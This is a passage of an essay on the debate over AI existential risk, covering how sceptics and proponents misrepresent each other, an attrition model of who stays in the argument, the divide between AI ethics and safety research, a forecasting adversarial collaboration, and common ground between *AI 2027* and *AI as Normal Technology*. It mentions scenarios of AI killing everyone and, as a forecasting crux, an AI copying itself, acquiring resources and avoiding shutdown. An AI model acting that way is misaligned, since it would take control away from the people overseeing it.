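The user who copied the post replied that even the straw men reflect what many people believe, which is a fair defence of a list of first impressions. But Krueger called the heuristics "good" in his title and put his warning at the end. Another reader suggested moving the warning to the top, and cited experiments in which false information continued to influence people even after a specific warning.

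Some readers strengthened the objections themselves. One, who already knew the arguments for AI risk, still found six of the eight heuristics compelling, all but the ones about outsiders and science fiction. Another stayed away from AI safety for years because the work offered so little feedback, but eventually decided it was worth doing anyway. That was the strong version of an objection, and a better explanation of instrumental convergence would not have changed this reader's mind.

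Irving's annoyance hurt the discussion more than the field, since Irving stayed in safety research and later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The reactions Krueger had described also persisted. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) recalls that the White House press secretary couldn't suppress her laughter when a reporter asked at a press conference whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI.

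### Deniers and doomers

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, treats much of the doubt about AI risk as science denial. He defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or "unwarranted doubt" that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He compares it with climate change denial, which has delayed government action, and says people should call it out wherever they see it. But he thinks "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about superintelligence, because there is less evidence and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. He also describes sceptics as very smart, ethical people who have made a great mistake.

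He had some reason to be annoyed. He quotes a long list of things critics have called safety researchers or their concerns, including "crypto-religious", "paranoid", "comical" and "AI weenies".

But the comparison with climate science is weak. Someone who denies that the planet is warming has to reject many thermometer readings. Yampolskiy finds his consensus in the AI safety community "and beyond it", and his evidence is open letters and new research centres. People mostly join the safety community because they already think the risk is serious, so agreeing on that point is almost a condition of joining. He also discounts AI researchers outside AI safety as the wrong experts, like a cement specialist advising on where to put the emergency exits. That is reasonable up to a point, but relying on the safety community while discounting other AI researchers leaves hardly anyone qualified to disagree.

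Yampolskiy attributes scepticism to lack of expertise, the wrong expertise, a professional habit of doubting things, ignorance of the literature, bias and conflicts of interest. He also describes "Skeptics of Strawman", who have met only weaker arguments. That description surely fits some critics. His closest description of an informed critic is someone who finds a flaw in one route to dangerous AI and then dismisses the danger altogether. Thorstad and Gallow, who each read the argument closely and questioned particular steps, don't fit any of his explanations very well.

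He also thinks the denialist's position is scientifically unsound because somebody could build a dangerous AI on purpose. Most critics would grant that somebody could, but this doesn't answer them, because they usually dispute whether an AI would seek power when nobody wanted it to.

The usual insult in the other direction is "doomer". It covers both Yudkowsky and Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks humanity will very probably survive, so a critic who refutes "the doomers" may have answered only one of them. In the comments on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a reader objected to the idea of a single doomer movement and said that such rhetoric mainly helps a writer stay on a "high horse". "Denier" has the same fault, because it groups people who have never read Bostrom with people who have found a specific mistake in his work.

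People also leave because they are tired of repeating themselves. *Do Not Start Arguments You Cannot Finish* describes a meeting in Britain of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The writer, a proponent, listened to a younger member explain the risk to a man who had hardly heard of it. The writer had heard it all before and felt only fatigue, though the objections were probably new to the man raising them. If the people who know the best replies stop giving them, newcomers will hear the argument from people who know the replies less well.

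### Who is left to ask

Proponents often say that critics haven't read the literature. Many haven't, but that would be true whether the argument was good or bad.

Suppose 1,000 people meet the argument in five stages, perhaps a talk, an article, a long essay, a book and a year of research. At each stage, 70% find it convincing enough to continue, and the rest leave.

| Stage | People who reach it | Leave unconvinced | Continue |
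|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Article | 700 | 210 | 490 |
| Essay | 490 | 147 | 343 |
| Book | 343 | 103 | 240 |
| Research | 240 | 72 | 168 |

At the end, 168 people know the argument thoroughly, and all of them believe it. The 832 who left got through an average of 2.3 stages, and more than a third of them heard only the talk. A proponent could truthfully say that the critics have read much less. But the calculation would give the same result for a false argument. Most people who know the case for a flat earth in detail presumably also believe it.

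A better argument might keep 80% of its audience at each stage. Then 328 people would finish, and they would be exactly as unanimous as the 168. An outsider can therefore learn very little from agreement among those who remain. It would help to know how many people left at each stage and why, but nobody records this.

Misstatements would do most of their damage at the start. If a talk about evil robots persuaded only 35% of the audience to continue, and nothing else changed, 84 people would finish instead of 168. The extra people who left would have rejected something that proponents don't believe, so their leaving wouldn't be evidence against the real argument. "You haven't read the literature" is a fair reply to these critics if the speaker names what they missed, but a poor one to the 72 people who left after a year of research.

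When effective altruists discussed this model on their forum, one commenter objected that it stops too soon. The people who go deepest may just have heard the most persuasive arguments first. If the claim is false and there are enough arguments, they will eventually reach the weak ones and the counterarguments, and reject the claim like everyone else. They might even end up with more accurate beliefs than the people who left early. The arithmetic supports this, since if 70% of people continue at each stage, fewer than one person in 1,000 would remain after twenty stages.

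The objection works only if people continue to leave at the same rate. Someone who has spent ten years on AI safety may have a salary, a reputation and most of their friends in the field, and might need a much stronger counterargument to leave than a newcomer would. But the model is also too simple, because some doubters stay. One participant in the discussion had engaged with the arguments, remained sceptical of the main ones and still spent a lot of time writing about AI risk. Another pointed out that people who leave after one round may have heard only one line of argument, such as the one about a sudden jump in ability, and so may not have rejected the others.

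*All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies* includes an exchange with someone close to leaving the debate, an organiser in the effective altruism movement who had spent a lot of time on the arguments about AI risk and written about why they had not convinced her. Irving told her that it would be ideal for her to work on something else, and that she could comfortably say she had thought about it without reaching a conclusion. This was kind and probably good advice for her, but if everyone in her position took it, the field would lose the doubters who know it best. Another reader disagreed with Irving, because the organiser had assessed the arguments more rigorously than anyone else that reader had come across. She answered that she wasn't ready to give up yet.

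Other people may stay but keep quiet. *Democratising Risk*, a post about how the movement treats its critics, says that authors should not have to fear putting their names to work that challenges the current orthodoxy. It asks for protection for whistleblowers, money for critical work and less dependence on a few large funders. The post comes from people with a grievance, and it doesn't show how common such fear is. But researchers have a reason to hide their doubts if they depend on a funder who believes the argument, and their silence would make the remaining group look more unanimous than it is.

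If informed critics leave the debate, proponents may have to write the criticism themselves. One writer who worries about superintelligence looked for good short arguments on the other side and recommended Zador and LeCun's article on the Terminator, Grace's counterarguments and Krueger's list. Grace and Krueger both think it is reasonable to worry about the risk.

### Ethics and safety

Researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety both say that companies are careless with AI, yet they often work separately. *AI Risks* (2023) describes several factions that sometimes attack one another's views in open letters and essays, but more often present their own view as though there were no alternative. Ignoring other views can have a similar effect on an outsider to misrepresenting them, because the outsider hears only one side.

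*Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within AI ethics or within AI safety. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two fields, so most of the contact could end if a few people left.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the relative sizes of the two fields. If they were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would be within a field. If one field had 90% of the researchers, random choice would already give 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). The concentration of links in a few papers is better evidence of a divide, though it doesn't show that misstatement caused it. Researchers in different fields, such as heart surgery and dermatology, rarely write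 papers together even when there is no dispute between them.

Some of the distance may come from different ideas about what to study. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) connects disputes among responsible AI researchers with an older one between functionalism and constructivism. Very roughly, a functionalist tests a model by itself and records what it can do, while a constructivist studies the model together with the people and institutions around it. Suppose a bank's lending software turns down too many applicants from one district. The functionalist looks for the fault in the software, while the constructivist also asks who chose the data and why the bank trusts the result. The two could misunderstand each other even if neither misquoted anyone.

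After the open letters of 2023, many people complained that talk of extinction was a distraction, while safety researchers have seldom asked ethics researchers to be quieter. But safety researchers do rank the problems. Hinton, for example, has called the prospect of digital intelligence replacing us a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, although he also said that those need urgent attention now. An ethics researcher can reasonably take this to mean that he considers their work less important.

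*A Response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI's* argues that the two groups need some of the same research. Developers don't understand the inner workings of language models well enough to stop them from making things up, and that ignorance is also a reason to worry about more powerful systems. Better tools for inspecting models would help with both problems. This is a good answer to the view that the two kinds of work are entirely separate, though it doesn't show which to fund when their methods differ.

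### Forty hours of argument

Fair treatment seems to encourage people to reply. Harms began his long answer to Bentham's Bulldog by calling him smart, substantive and clearly sincere. He recommended the review to his readers even though he rejected its conclusion. Barnett and colleagues also write that they want to engage with their critics, but few of those critics would see their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, as an invitation to reply.

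The Forecasting Research Institute took a more systematic approach by running an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together 22 people for about eight weeks in 2023. The 11 concerned participants were all experts on AI or existential risk. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Participants read background material, argued with each other and revised their forecasts. Each reported spending between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 40.

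The table gives the median answer in each group.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

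The gap in the first two rows shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer, so this isn't much of a change. The concerned group still thought a catastrophe was more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, both during the project and in surveys afterwards. If the sceptics had been rejecting a story about evil robots, forty hours with people who don't believe that story should have made a visible difference. The project may still understate the effect of better explanations on other people, because its organisers looked for participants who disagreed strongly and paid them to take part. Someone whose doubts rest on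 a misleading headline might change their mind much more easily than a superforecaster.

The lower rows would surprise anyone who knew the sceptics only from a hostile paraphrase. The sceptics thought powerful AI was possible and gave it a 30% chance of eventually doing terrible harm, defined as extinction or a large fall in population or human wellbeing. They expected all this to take centuries. The two groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how difficult it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Most of these points are premises in Carlsmith's argument or similar to them.

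The two groups' answers reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Neither habit is a distortion of the other side's view, so correcting distortions can't remove either habit.

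Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether a group such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could, without human help, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut off. The answer should close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

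That is less feeble than it sounds, because a gap measured in percentage points can hide how much people have changed their minds. Suppose METR does find such a system, and a sceptic's estimate of the risk rises from 0.1% to 1% while a concerned expert's rises from 20% to 25%. The sceptic now thinks the danger is ten times as great, yet the gap between them has grown from 19.9 points to 24.

### A list both sides could sign

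In 2025, two very different views of AI's future became popular reference points. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay presented AI as normal technology. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. In one of its two endings, the AI kills everyone. In November, writers from both camps jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

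They agreed on more than a reader of either work might expect:

- Until "strong AGI" arrives, AI will behave like a normal technology. If strong AGI arrived and spread in the near future, it would not be one.
- It may not arrive this decade, and AI systems may continue to fail at mundane tasks.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so AI systems shouldn't make important decisions or control critical infrastructure.
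- Companies should be more open about their systems and allow audits, and governments need people who understand the industry.
- A secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

The list contradicts several familiar paraphrases. Critics can't accurately say that Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who signed a statement that superintelligence may not come before 2030, are certain it will arrive by 2027, nor can proponents say that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is no big deal or that alignment is solved.

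It is much less clear that anyone changed their mind. The writers didn't publish estimates from before and after, so there is nothing to compare. Much of the agreement is also conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that strong AGI would be abnormal if it came soon, while still thinking its early arrival very unlikely. *AI 2027* could accept that AI will be normal until strong AGI arrives, while still expecting it soon. Both groups could therefore sign the same sentence without changing their views. The text also comes from a few writers who were willing to work together, and people who had already given up on the other side would not have joined them.

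In both projects, accurate restatement mostly served to show where people disagreed. The forecasters disagreed about how fast the world changes and how far to trust a long chain of reasoning, and the joint authors disagreed largely about when strong AGI will arrive. Knowing this doesn't narrow the gap between estimates of 0.12% and 20%, but it lets people stop arguing about things they already agree on. The joint authors, for example, could recommend audits without first settling the date.
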